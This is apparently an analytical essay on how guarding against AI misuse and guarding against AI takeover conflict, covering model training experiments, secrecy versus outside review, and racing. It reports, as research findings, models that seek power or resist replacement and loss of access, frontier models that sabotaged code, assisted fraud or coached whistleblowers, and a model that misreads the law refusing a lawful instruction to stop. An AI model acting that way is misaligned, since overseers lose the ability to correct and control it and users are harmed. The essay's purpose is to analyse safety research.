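Del Pinal, Lee and Ohn (2026) tested part of this trade-off in *A Virtuous AI is an Existential Risk* by training open models on three written sets of principles. The first described a generic helpful and harmless assistant. The second, based on Aristotle's ethics, described a virtuous agent with autonomy, self-respect and a sense of justice. The third, based on Aristotle's notorious account of the "natural slave", described a subordinate agent that accepts the goals people set for it.

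The researchers then measured how far each model sought power or resisted control. They asked whether it endorsed each of 779 statements, such as one about obtaining as much influence as possible. They also put larger models into 240 invented workplace situations, in which a model might learn that its organisation planned to replace it or cut its access. To measure misuse, they asked the models for help with weapons, cybercrime, harassment and similar harms.

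The subordinate models were the least inclined to seek power or resist, and the most willing to help with harmful requests. The virtuous models did well at refusing harmful requests but scored worst on power-seeking and resistance. The pattern also appeared in larger models and in the workplace tests. When the researchers took a model with generic safety training and trained it further as a subordinate, it became less power-seeking and easier to misuse.

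This is good evidence that deference and refusal can conflict, but it doesn't show that alignment makes a model more dangerous overall. Before safety training, the smallest model gave unsafe answers to 96 per cent of the harmful requests, and training on any of the three sets of principles tended to lower that rate. The subordinate models were less safe only in comparison with the other trained models.

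The power-seeking score is also open to question. Del Pinal and colleagues acknowledge that it measures dispositions such as standing one's ground, rather than a model's ultimate goals. In one of their tests, a second AI system played someone with plausible authority and pressed the model to hand over control, for reasons that ranged from fair to arbitrary. A company worried about misuse would want the model to refuse an arbitrary demand, but refusing raises the model's risk score.

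The survey *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes corrigible agents, which accept correction from people with legitimate authority, from submissive ones, which follow any instruction, including a malicious one. This distinction may explain much of the result, because the subordinate principles described an agent much closer to the submissive type. A model that deferred to its developer's safety staff but not to every user might do better on both measures, although the survey calls building such an agent an unsolved problem.

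One proposal is to give the model a standard that doesn't depend on its operator's wishes. An article in Lawfare argues that AI agents in government should refuse to break a core set of constitutional and criminal laws, rather than act as obedient "AI henchmen". This would help against an official who gives plainly illegal orders. It would help less where the law is unclear, because the outcome would then depend on how the model reads the law. A model that misread it might refuse a lawful instruction to stop.

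Current models make both kinds of error. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes frontier models that assisted fraud and others that sabotaged code or coached whistleblowers, and it classes all of these as alignment failures. A company that defines alignment this broadly can't improve its results just by making its models more obedient, which should reduce the conflict that Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung describe.

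Some spending helps protect against both human coups and AI takeover. In *AI-enabled coups*, a discussion of how a small group might use AI to seize power, one participant thinks that a government which demanded alignment audits out of fear of human plotters would also reduce the danger from the models. The same participant warns that some other measures against human coups could make an AI takeover more likely.

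### Secrecy and outside review

A company that fears spies wants few people to know about its most advanced models, but one that fears the models themselves has good reason to let outsiders examine them, because its own staff may miss a problem or have an interest in playing it down. OpenAI's dismissal of Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had himself warned about foreign spies, shows that these aims can clash directly. By his account, OpenAI said it fired him for sharing a document about safety and security with outside researchers.

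Anthropic's four incidents in 2026 support both aims. One was discovered because the company was preparing files for METR, but all four happened in tests that another outside organisation had built.

Guarding against spies conflicts with outside review less than it may seem, because reviewers seldom need the weights or research secrets that spies want. Reviewers can question the model and read records of its behaviour on the company's own machines, without copying anything. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung accordingly count outside risk assessments, even with comprehensive access, among the measures that could reduce both dangers.

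That answer works well for weights but less well for know-how. A reviewer who wants to find out why a model misbehaves may need to study how the company trained it, and will remember the method afterward. The company can vet reviewers and bind them to confidentiality, but the public then has to trust people who have seen evidence it can't check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) tries to balance secrecy and outside scrutiny, with separate rules on what the company may redact and what access its outside reviewers get. For some of its most capable models, heavy redaction triggers an outside review.

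Publishing a model's weights, the extreme form of openness, lets researchers with little money study the model without anyone's permission, but it also lets criminals remove its safeguards. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung expect that reducing one of the two risks will increase the other in at least some realistic cases, so here a company has to decide which danger it considers worse.

### Racing a rival and slowing down

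Rivalry between states strengthens the case for secrecy and against delay. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) argues that a race between the United States and China would leave less time and money for alignment research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on safety. Each month of delay adds to the risk if the main danger is a hostile state with better AI, but if the main danger is a misaligned model, researchers may use that month to find the flaw.

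Companies face a commercial version of this choice. When Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause in February 2026, one executive said it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. GovAI notes that the same revision turned RAND's SL4, the level meant to stop most state-backed hackers, into a recommendation for the whole industry, although Anthropic didn't lower any protection it already had. Competition therefore weakened the company's promises about espionage as well as its promise to pause, which shows that fear of rivals doesn't reliably produce better defences against them.

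In June 2024, Aschenbrenner made the best-known argument for racing. He wrote that if the United States built a healthy lead by racing, it could later "cash in" part of that lead by pausing to work on alignment at the critical moment, because no rival would be close behind.

Rendall and colleagues reply that the plan requires too much to go right. China would have to let the United States reach superintelligence without attacking first. The American government would have to want to use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration does. A US monopoly could also give a dictator at home enormous power. They doubt that China is racing at all, because neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race and Washington has repeatedly loosened its controls on chip exports. This is reasonable evidence against an all-out race, but they note that it concerns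 China's public behaviour, and a secret programme would look much the same from outside.

The two kinds of protection are strongly connected for a company or country that hopes to use its lead to slow down and study its systems. That lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model, so excellent security has to come first. Even someone who cares only about misalignment should want to prevent theft, because it could take away the time that alignment research needs.

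However, a lab with a lead may not use it well. Anthropic's pause in November 2026 applied to the general release of new advanced models, and such a pause protects more against malicious customers than against a misaligned model inside the lab.

Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research with China might succeed even if agreements to limit AI fail, because whichever country built advanced AI first would then be more likely to know how to align it. Two of the three also wrote the paper on alignment and misuse, whose argument applies here because a technique that gives people precise control over a model would also help a malicious government. Tests that reveal a model's hidden aims, or methods that make a model harder to jailbreak, would probably be safer to share.
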